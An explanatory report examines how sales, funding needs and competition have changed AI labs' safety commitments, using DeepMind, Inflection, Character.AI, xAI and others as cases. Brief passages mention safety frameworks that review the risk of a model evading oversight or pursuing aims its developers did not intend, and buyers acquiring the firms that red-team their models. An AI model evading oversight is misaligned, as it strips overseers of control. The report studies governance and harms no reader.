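# How Financial Distress and Acquisitions of AI Labs Reshape Safety Commitments

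## Safety commitments, and how a sale or a shortage of money can change them

Frontier labs, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available, have made many promises to limit the harm those models could do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, have each published a policy on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and each company or its parent has also made promises to governments. Building these models is very expensive, and some labs have been acquired, run short of cash or changed their ownership structure to bring in investors.

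A safety commitment is any promise by a lab to limit the risks of its models, whether made in a public pledge, company policy, contract, charter or legal filing. Most of these promises depend on particular people at the company being willing to keep them, and a sale or a shortage of money can replace those people or change what they can afford. It can also change the written policies, the governance structure around them, and the staff who do the safety work.

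The most detailed policies are safety frameworks, in which a lab sets out how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a risk threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their core as "if-then commitments". Anthropic's framework had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests showed that a model had reached it, the company had to upgrade its security and its controls on use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve published frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision, so a new owner who dislikes a threshold could change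 it without breaking the policy.

A lab's governance structure determines who appoints its directors and whose interests they must serve. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm that capped returns for investors and employees, and any value above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) says that the size of the cap is not transparent. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn this arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and release it from the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to secure more investment. After public objections, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, as the legal publication Lawfare recounts.

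Staff are the least visible of the three. They run the tests, interpret the results and tell executives when a model is not ready, so a buyer can keep a lab's safety framework unchanged and still lose the people who carry it out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weak points in AI governance, argues that no outside body takes over when a lab's internal safety governance fails or key personnel leave, and gives the 2024 departures from OpenAI as its example.

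### Who can change a promise, and who can enforce it

A commitment's strength depends on whether the lab can change it without anyone's consent and whether an outsider can do anything about a breach. A public pledge is the weakest kind on both counts.

The best-known pledges date from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds the fact sheet in its entry *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments include testing systems before release, partly through independent experts, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

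*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how far the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that had enough evidence in the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Because the study counted only what companies had disclosed, a company that scored zero may have acted without saying so. The White House had attached no penalty to the commitments and had no mechanism to monitor compliance, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had acted.

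The Seoul commitments of May 2024 go further. The UK and South Korean governments announced them with sixteen signatories, and four more companies joined later. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits signatories to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. It also lets them change their approach if they explain their reasons in public. By November 2025 eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Neither the Seoul text nor the White House fact sheet has a provision for a signatory that changes owners.

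A published framework is somewhat stronger, mainly because it is specific enough for outsiders to notice when a lab retreats from it, but the lab alone still writes it and can rewrite it. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, as a voluntary framework. The company issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its policy page includes marked-up copies that show the changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also has a procedure for employees to report breaches without retaliation, which is a real check as long as the company maintains it.

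When a lab makes a safety commitment in a contract, the other party can sue if the lab breaks it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its *M&A Annual Review 2025*, notes that buyers and sellers of AI companies increasingly tie payment to covenants (promises within a contract) on matters such as model quality, uptime or safety. The lab cannot drop a covenant alone, but the two parties can agree to drop it without telling anyone. Contracts with customers are also weaker because the customer may be the one pressing for looser terms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a confrontation in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War over military use of AI.

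A charter provision is part of the legal documents that create a company and state its purpose. Directors, and usually shareholders, must vote to change it. The leading example is OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce, so opponents of the 2024 plan wrote to them. OpenAI also has a published statement of principles called the Charter, but it is a pledge, not a charter provision. In its "assist clause", OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

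The strongest safety commitments are statutory duties, which only legislators can remove and public authorities can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The research organization GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that similar laws in New York and the EU also drew on the labs' voluntary frameworks. The developer still chooses much of the framework's content, so a lab under new ownership would need to have a framework but could write a weaker one.

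This order is approximate. A well-drafted contract may hold better than a charter if the other party is determined to enforce the contract and the shareholders all want the charter changed. In a sale, a commitment's strength depends on whether anyone outside the deal has a say over it, and outsiders almost never have a say over pledges and frameworks.

### What each transaction does to the company that made the promise

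A promise belongs to a legal entity, and the entity, its owners and its staff can be separated in several ways. Lawyers call it a change of control when a transaction gives different people the power to appoint the board or direct the company. Some transactions that matter for AI labs cause a change of control, and others have much of the same effect without one.

| Transaction | The company that promised | Its owners | Its staff |
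|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase: a buyer acquires the company's shares | Survives with its contracts and policies; the buyer picks the board | Sell their shares to the buyer | Keep the same employer, under new direction |
| Asset sale: a buyer acquires selected assets, such as models, code and data | Survives, often as a shell, with any promises the buyer did not take on | Own a company that now holds mostly the proceeds | May move to the buyer, stay or lose their jobs |
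| License-and-hire deal: a large company hires most of the team and licenses the technology | Survives without most of its team | Usually keep their shares and may receive money from the license | Key people join the large company; the rest stay |
| Recapitalization: a change in who holds which shares and rights, without a sale of the business to an outsider | Survives, sometimes in a new legal form | Largely the same people, with different rights | Keep their jobs; the value of their shares may change |
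| Public offering: the company sells shares on a stock exchange | Survives, with new duties of disclosure | Public investors join the earlier owners | Keep their jobs and can eventually sell shares |
| Bankruptcy: a court supervises the company's debts | Reorganizes, or sells its assets and closes | Often lose most or all of their stake to creditors | Face layoffs; some may stay on |

Of these, a share purchase formally changes the safety commitments least, though it sounds the most drastic. The company and its published framework stay the same, but different people can now revise the framework, as soon as the next day.

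In an asset sale, the model can go to a buyer who made no safety promises, while the promises stay with a seller that no longer has a model to apply them to. License-and-hire deals similarly separate staff from the company that made the promises. Morrison Foerster cites the deals involving Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Windsurf, which makes coding software, and says the smaller company remains a separate entity with its own capital. The firm attributes the popularity of such structures to high valuations, regulatory constraints and the difficulty of valuing AI assets. It also describes minority investments tied to long-term contracts for cloud computing and chips. These leave the lab's board formally in place, but a lab that depends on one investor for both money and computing power may find it hard to refuse that investor's demands.

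### Distress, the need for capital, and competition

Observers blame three different pressures for the same retreats from safety commitments, and each pressure has a different remedy. A company is in financial distress when it cannot pay its debts or planned costs without new money, a sale or a court process. Read literally, that definition covers any lab that plans to spend more than it earns, including some that investors are eager to fund. A more useful test is whether the company can still turn an investor down. By that test, a lab with two months of cash and one bidder is in distress and has to accept the bidder's terms, while a lab with several willing backers only needs capital.

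OpenAI at the end of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell financial distress from a large need for capital. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It is still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, has given investors more time, and has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. But it also expects revenue to triple in 2027 to about $105 billion. Anthropic, by comparison, had an operating loss of $567 million last quarter, against about $13.5 billion at OpenAI, and raised more than $100 billion in a public offering in November, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). OpenAI appears to need a huge amount of capital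 on worsening terms. This could turn into distress if investors stopped offering terms at all, but they have not.

The need for capital can change a lab's governance even without an emergency. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's leaders justified a plan to remove the nonprofit's control of the company by saying it would bring in investment.

Competition can lead a lab to change its safety commitments even without a sale or a shortage of money. Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,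 a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the company had always kept the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The change therefore looks more like the use of that right than a breach, although readers of the original pledge may not have noticed that the right existed.

Nine months later, in the same month as its public offering, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. New funding or a strong market position may have made the pause easier to afford, or the decision may have had little to do with either.

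Timing can help distinguish these pressures. If competition is responsible, rivals should loosen their policies at around the same time, whatever their finances. Changes driven by a need for capital should cluster around funding rounds and concern the things investors care about, such as control and caps on returns. Distress should show up first as layoffs and hurried deals. But a lab is often under all three pressures at once.

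Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, and all of them except Microsoft spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's amount, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The companies best placed to rescue the labs could therefore run into trouble at the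 same time.

### What kinds of evidence exist

There are no controlled experiments on how a sale or a shortage of money affects safety commitments, because nobody can randomly assign some labs to be sold and others to stay independent. Careful before-and-after comparisons are also rare. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored companies at a single date, so their results cannot show whether a change of ownership raised or lowered any company's score.

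Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. The histories of the labs themselves are the most relevant, but there are few of them and each has several possible explanations. Economic theory gives reasons to expect promises to weaken when owners or finances change, but no estimate of how much. Studies of hospitals, airlines and other industries provide the kind of data that is missing for AI labs. Many use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group, such as firms with new owners, with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. These comparisons can mislead because buyers choose their targets, and firms short of money may have been careless before the money ran out. Law is another source of evidence, since it determines which promises a buyer or a court must respect. Companies in other fields have also long made promises at the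 time of a sale, and in some cases regulators or courts later had to decide whether those promises still counted.

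## Labs taken over by large technology companies: DeepMind and Inflection

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014. Ten years later Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a California startup that made a chatbot called Pi, but did not buy the company. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded both labs. DeepMind's founders asked Google for safety promises as conditions of the sale. Inflection made its safety promises to the public, the most detailed less than five months before the Microsoft deal.

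### The conditions DeepMind's founders set

DeepMind's founders asked Google to create an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of their technology, and to promise that nobody would use it for military purposes.

There is good evidence that the board existed. The public first learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and senior DeepMind staff later confirmed its existence. Three years after the sale, the Guardian reported that Google had agreed to the board as part of the deal. The staff would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had kept the agreement.

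The military condition is harder to establish because neither company has published the sale contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had just resigned from the lab, calls the condition an explicit promise in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He also quotes an interview with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind until August 2026. The interviewer said Hassabis had signed a contract in 2014 ruling out military use. Hassabis defended the lab's current military work and did not dispute that the contract existed.

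Whatever their exact wording, both conditions had a weakness common to any promise made to a seller. The investors and founders were best placed to hold Google to its word, but the investors had taken their profit and the founders now worked for Google. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article based largely on anonymous interviews, puts the price at $600 million and the early backers' return at 5,000%.

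### The talks on independence

DeepMind's managers then spent years seeking a stronger guarantee, a separate legal structure for their research. Google called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cited people familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes the report's opening. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds from the same report that the managers had proposed a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. No one has published the proposals, so it is uncertain how much independence the managers asked for.

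Google likely kept control of DeepMind because it was funding the lab. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google covered the loss. DeepMind had no other source of money on that scale to bargain with.

Two years later, in April 2023, Google made the question moot by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that the merger was meant to speed up Google's work and keep it from falling behind rivals. From then on, the lab the founders had wanted to protect was part of the group building Google's main AI products.

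### From a weapons pledge to a Pentagon contract

The military promise lasted longer than the hopes of independence, and for a while Google as a whole moved closer to the founders' position. In 2018, four years after the sale and after staff protests over a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. DeepMind signed a public pledge that year not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as did Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

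On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that their core was always that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that a principle is something a company commits to in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. Turner has the better argument. Without the list, a company may still decline a weapons contract after weighing benefits and harms, but an employee or a journalist can no longer point to a rule that it has broken.

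The change soon mattered. In late April 2026 the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". According to the reported text, the two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google can't veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The requirement to adjust filters affects more than weapons, because labs also use filters to keep their other safety commitments.

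On 1 May, the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The department has therefore confirmed that the agreement exists, but its wording is known from press reports.

Turner's essay is the most detailed account of how staff tried to prevent it, though he warns that readers cannot check what he says about private conversations. He helped gather about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, and more than 600 employees signed a later letter to Google's chief executive. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body of senior staff. Hassabis sent him to two senior policy people, who Turner says never gave him an assessment before Google signed. He says nobody rejected the proposal, but no one had both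 the authority and the wish to carry it forward.

In February 2026, however, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had succeeded. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records indicating that an internal ethics review came before the withdrawal. This suggests that some internal review still has force, at least where the military purpose is plain from the start. Reviewers have much less to examine when a contract allows any lawful purpose.

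Protest continued through the autumn. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were about to (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). On 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on disputes over union recognition, to allow a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff. Google replied that it had "acted in good faith from the outset" (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026, relaying WIRED).

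Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that the organizers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds and that the vote was coming soon. A collective agreement granting that right would give Google's promises a counterparty independent of Google, which they have lacked since 2014. It might still be hard to enforce, because in Britain a collective agreement is legally binding only if the parties say so in writing, though its terms can become part of individual employment contracts.

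The people who made the original promises have been leaving their posts. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman, and Dean left to start a company that Google will invest in, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this resulted from the sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the Pentagon deal, calls it a cautionary tale about selling on conditions. But the Pentagon pressed independent labs for similar terms in the same months. OpenAI signed in February 2026 and said its contract kept limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Turner thinks Google's restrictions are weaker than OpenAI's. Three labs are too few to separate the effect of ownership from other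 factors, but Google's size gave the government more ways to put pressure on it, including its many other federal contracts and its antitrust cases. A standalone DeepMind would have had fewer of these, but also less money to fall back on if it refused.

### What DeepMind kept and gained

DeepMind lost these conditions, but it also gained from the takeover. Google has funded the lab for more than a decade, including years when it spent far more than it earned, and DeepMind has not had to sell control to outside investors to pay for computing power. It still employs technical safety teams, and it has a detailed safety framework, first published in 2024.

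That framework sets thresholds that DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if the lab did nothing to prevent it. As of METR's December 2025 comparison, the framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks in the same comparison list neither manipulation nor misalignment among their main risks. DeepMind's framework also includes conditions for halting both release and development.

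Google DeepMind wrote the framework ten years after the 2014 deal, and not because of it, when several rivals were writing theirs. The framework does not replace what the founders had asked for, since its thresholds concern what a model can do and do not limit which governments may buy it or for what. DeepMind can therefore have one of the more thorough policies on dangerous capabilities and also a contract its founders once tried to rule out. The acquisition seems a success if judged only by the framework, but a failure if judged by the sale conditions.

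Hassabis now seems to want a different kind of guarantee, one that would not depend on who owned the lab. In 2026 he called for a standards body for frontier labs within the US government, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms.

### How Microsoft took on Inflection's team

Inflection was a smaller and much younger company. Suleyman founded it in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist, and the investor Reid Hoffman, and released Pi in May 2023 as a friendly companion for everyday conversation. The fullest account of what happened next is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. The deal, announced on 19 March 2024, had five parts:

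- Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's staff, and almost all of the team moved. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on that date.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased a line of credit it had already given Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
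- Microsoft agreed to lend some of the former employees back to Inflection for technical support during a transition.

The CMA removed the prices from the public version. Press reports at the time, citing unnamed sources, put the total at about $650 million, with about $620 million for the license and the rest for the waiver.

Inflection kept its legal existence, its chatbot Pi, ownership of its technology and the right to license it to others, and Sean White became its chief executive. Microsoft, its largest partner, told the regulator that it had no use for a second chatbot or for Pi's users. Money seems to have been part of Inflection's reason for the deal. The regulator's decision describes a lab whose chatbot had failed to gain or hold many users, and a team that wanted to keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's resources. Inflection was struggling to keep pace, but it was not in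 a court process or, as far as anyone has shown, about to run out of cash.

The remaining company changed course at once. Inflection AI's announcement of the deal, *The new Inflection*, emphasized selling developers access to its models. In August 2024 the company capped free use of Pi to save computing power, and by March 2025 it was focusing on business customers and "less on chasing superintelligence", in the words of Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). More recently it has again described itself as a maker of emotionally intelligent personal AI.

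### What became of Inflection's promises

Inflection made many safety promises for a company of its size. It was one of the seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023, and in October, around the time of the UK's first AI safety summit, it published *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (Inflection AI, 2023). Most importantly, Inflection said it had an in-house safety team, independent of its product and technical teams, whose reviews could block a model's launch. The same team monitored for misuse around the clock. The company also promised a technical safety paper, safety documents with each new model, and a program that paid outsiders to report flaws, which it planned to open more widely to the public by the end of the year.

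Less than five months later, most of those people worked for Microsoft. The CMA's published text does not break down departures by role, so it is unknown how many of the safety staff left. But the launch veto also depended on leaders willing to obey it, and both the chief executive and the chief scientist had left.

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, two months after the deal, as a reduced company under a new chief executive. It had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, listed Inflection among the signatories without one in March 2025 and again in December 2025. The company appears never to have published one.

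A charitable explanation is that Inflection had stopped competing at the frontier and saw no need for a policy on extreme capabilities. But the pledge required a public explanation for a change of approach, and Inflection seems not to have published one, though it would have taken very little effort.

Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), which announced its White House commitments, was still on the company's website in 2026. The company's newer documents are narrower. Its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* deals with Pi users in distress, and its *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* deals mainly with abuse of the service, though it mentions a safety team. Both are sensible for a company that runs a companion chatbot, but neither covers the dangers that the 2023 policy discussed, such as biological weapons or stolen models.

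### Was it a merger?

The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had done anything a merger regulator could review. Microsoft argued that it had not. It said that employees had resigned and accepted individual offers, that no minimum number had to accept, and that hiring people is an ordinary part of a competitive labor market. It also said that the license only protected those employees from lawsuits over what they knew, and that Inflection still owned its products and controlled their future.

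On 4 September 2024 the CMA rejected this argument. The legal test in the UK is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise is defined as the activities of a business or part of them, whatever legal entity carries them on. The CMA looked at economic continuity and found that Inflection's earlier work had carried on inside Microsoft. The former team had brought its shared know-how, working habits and plans for consumer AI with it. The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, and concluded that a team with the relevant know-how could count as an enterprise even without other assets.

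The CMA still cleared the deal at the first stage because Pi had a tiny share of UK chatbot use and rivals did not see its emotional skills as a serious threat. With no harm to competition, the CMA had no reason to attach conditions. Its task was to protect competition, so it had no cause to ask who would now carry out the safety policy.

In applying merger law, the regulator treated Inflection's people and their work as having moved to Microsoft. But Inflection's safety commitments stayed with the original company, because nothing in the published deal transferred them and no authority had a reason to do so. The engineers who left were not personally bound by their old employer's policy. Microsoft had a license to use the technology but no duty to the public to whom Inflection had made its promises. Inflection, the only party that might have had grounds to sue, had sold its claims over the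 hiring.

Microsoft, which the former Inflection team joined, also signed the Seoul commitments and later published its own framework. But nobody can use that framework to hold Microsoft to what Inflection had said about a safety team with a veto.

### The same structure elsewhere

Other large companies quickly made similar deals. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology. That August Google hired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character.AI, and licensed its technology, while most of their colleagues stayed to run its chatbots. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and leading researchers of Windsurf. Within days another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, so Windsurf's people, technology and customers were divided between Google and Cognition.

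Character.AI shows that liability can sometimes follow people to a new employer even when a safety pledge does not. In October 2024, the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company over its chatbot, and she also named the two founders and Google, their new employer, as defendants. Someone relying on a voluntary safety policy would have had no comparable claim against Google.

The people hired may not stay with the buyer for long, either. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google hired him, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026). In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hired its founder, which suggests that the structure has spread beyond makers of AI models. Dean's departure reversed this arrangement, with Google investing in a company that its own departing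 staff were founding.

Repeated staff moves are worse for a lab's safety commitments than a single move. After the first move, a former employee's new colleagues at least know what the old company promised. After two or three, the team that understood why a rule existed may be spread across several firms, none of which made the promise.

### When the buyer acquires the tester

Labs also rely on outside firms to test their models, and those firms can be acquired too. OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source tool for finding weaknesses in AI applications. Beacon, which is not a frontier lab, has bought Haize Labs, a startup that automatically attacks models to find what makes them misbehave.

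OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, whose customers can use its tool to test products built on models from OpenAI and its competitors. The code is open, so OpenAI cannot stop anyone from using the existing version or developing a separate one. But OpenAI employs the staff who decide which new attacks the tool will include, and those attacks may make its own models look bad. A rival lab might also hesitate to let an OpenAI subsidiary see where its models fail. Even if OpenAI never interferes, customers have less reason to trust a good result for an OpenAI model.

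Haize Labs has no such direct conflict, because its new owner does not sell a competing frontier model. The danger is that the owner may find it more profitable to move Haize's staff to other work, since testing models for labs is a small market with a few demanding customers. The labs would then lose a tester even though no one meant to weaken oversight.

Neither case has yet produced public evidence of softer tests. Such evidence would be hard to find, because clients usually control whether results are published. The best available signs are indirect: whether Promptfoo keeps adding attacks that succeed against OpenAI's models, and whether other labs keep using it.

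Both the White House commitments and Inflection's policy relied partly on outside experts. If a lab buys the firm that tests it, that work becomes internal testing even if the same people do it, and the lab has to find another tester to keep a promise of independent review. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have no shares for a lab to buy, but they still depend on labs for access to models and compete with them for staff.

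## Labs rescued when money ran short: xAI and Stability AI

xAI and Stability AI had more urgent money problems than DeepMind and Inflection, which both needed a richer partner but were not about to run out of cash when they found one. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, was losing more than $500 million a month when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, could not pay its suppliers by the time a group of investors took it over in June 2024.

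### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC, and called it a safer alternative to OpenAI. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, the month it raised $6 billion. The company did not announce or explain the change. Investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but this is only a guess, since they also fund public benefit corporations such as Anthropic.

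In March 2025 xAI used its own shares to buy X, the social network Musk had acquired as Twitter in 2022. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt. The deal gave xAI data and a large audience for Grok, but xAI also took on X's debt. That summer xAI borrowed another $5 billion, and SpaceX invested $2 billion in it.

Spending rose even faster than borrowing. Research costs in SpaceX's AI segment, which combines xAI and X, rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*).

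SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, giving investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, as Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reported. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

xAI was probably not yet in distress when SpaceX acquired it, but it would have needed another very large funding round within the year. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions in debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. But xAI had raised $20 billion only the month before the merger, as Asplund notes in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, and a lab that can raise that much can still turn an investor down. However, SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on AI equipment in the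 first quarter of 2026, and at that rate $20 billion lasts less than eight months.

Most of xAI's remaining co-founders left between February and late March. Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

SpaceX, which had rescued xAI, soon needed money too. Its cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion in the first quarter, and its debt reached $29.1 billion. On 12 June it listed on the stock exchange and raised $75 billion, after offering about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135 each (SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026)). The new shareholders have little say over how the company treats safety. Their shares carry one vote each, while shares in Musk's special class carry ten and elect most of the board. The bylaws also require arbitration for some shareholder claims. Musk's largest stock award depends on SpaceX's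 market value and on a Mars colony of at least a million people.

SpaceX has also begun renting computing power to Anthropic, which competes with Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two data centers that xAI had built, according to a prospectus passage quoted in a forum thread (cachecow's *SpaceX S-1*). SiliconANGLE reported that cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion revenue in the second quarter. One customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue (The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*).

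The rental income makes the AI business less dependent on Grok's success. It might ease the pressure to release models quickly, or it might make Grok a side business with less money for everything, including safety. Under the rental arrangement, Anthropic's promise to protect its model weights also depends partly on the security of a competitor's buildings.

### The safety framework before and after the sale

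xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, revised it on 30 December, about a month before the sale, and rewrote it on 30 June 2026, less than three weeks after SpaceX's listing. The three texts are xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

| Clause | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
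|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for release | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of lying under pressure | Same | No numbers; xAI must judge the risks "acceptable", with a safety margin |
| Testing | Named public tests of dangerous knowledge, hacking skill and honesty | Same tests, plus a review of results before release | No named tests; evaluation before public release and a full risk assessment at least once a year |
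| Outside review | Four named outside bodies helped identify dangerous steps; xAI may give outside testers unredacted reports | Same | No named partners and no section on outside review; testing by human experts counts as extra evidence |
| Responsible people | "Risk owners", not named | Not named, but they must carry out periodic audits | Risk owners, still not named |
| Internal use | No review | Review of risks such as a model evading oversight, before extensive use inside xAI | No separate review; the general risk process covers use of the model |
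| Definition of catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No number |
| SpaceX | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The December changes were small, and most of them follow from California law. Senate Bill 53 took effect two days later, and xAI stated in the new text that it complied. The lower death-toll threshold comes directly from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the law also covers internal use.

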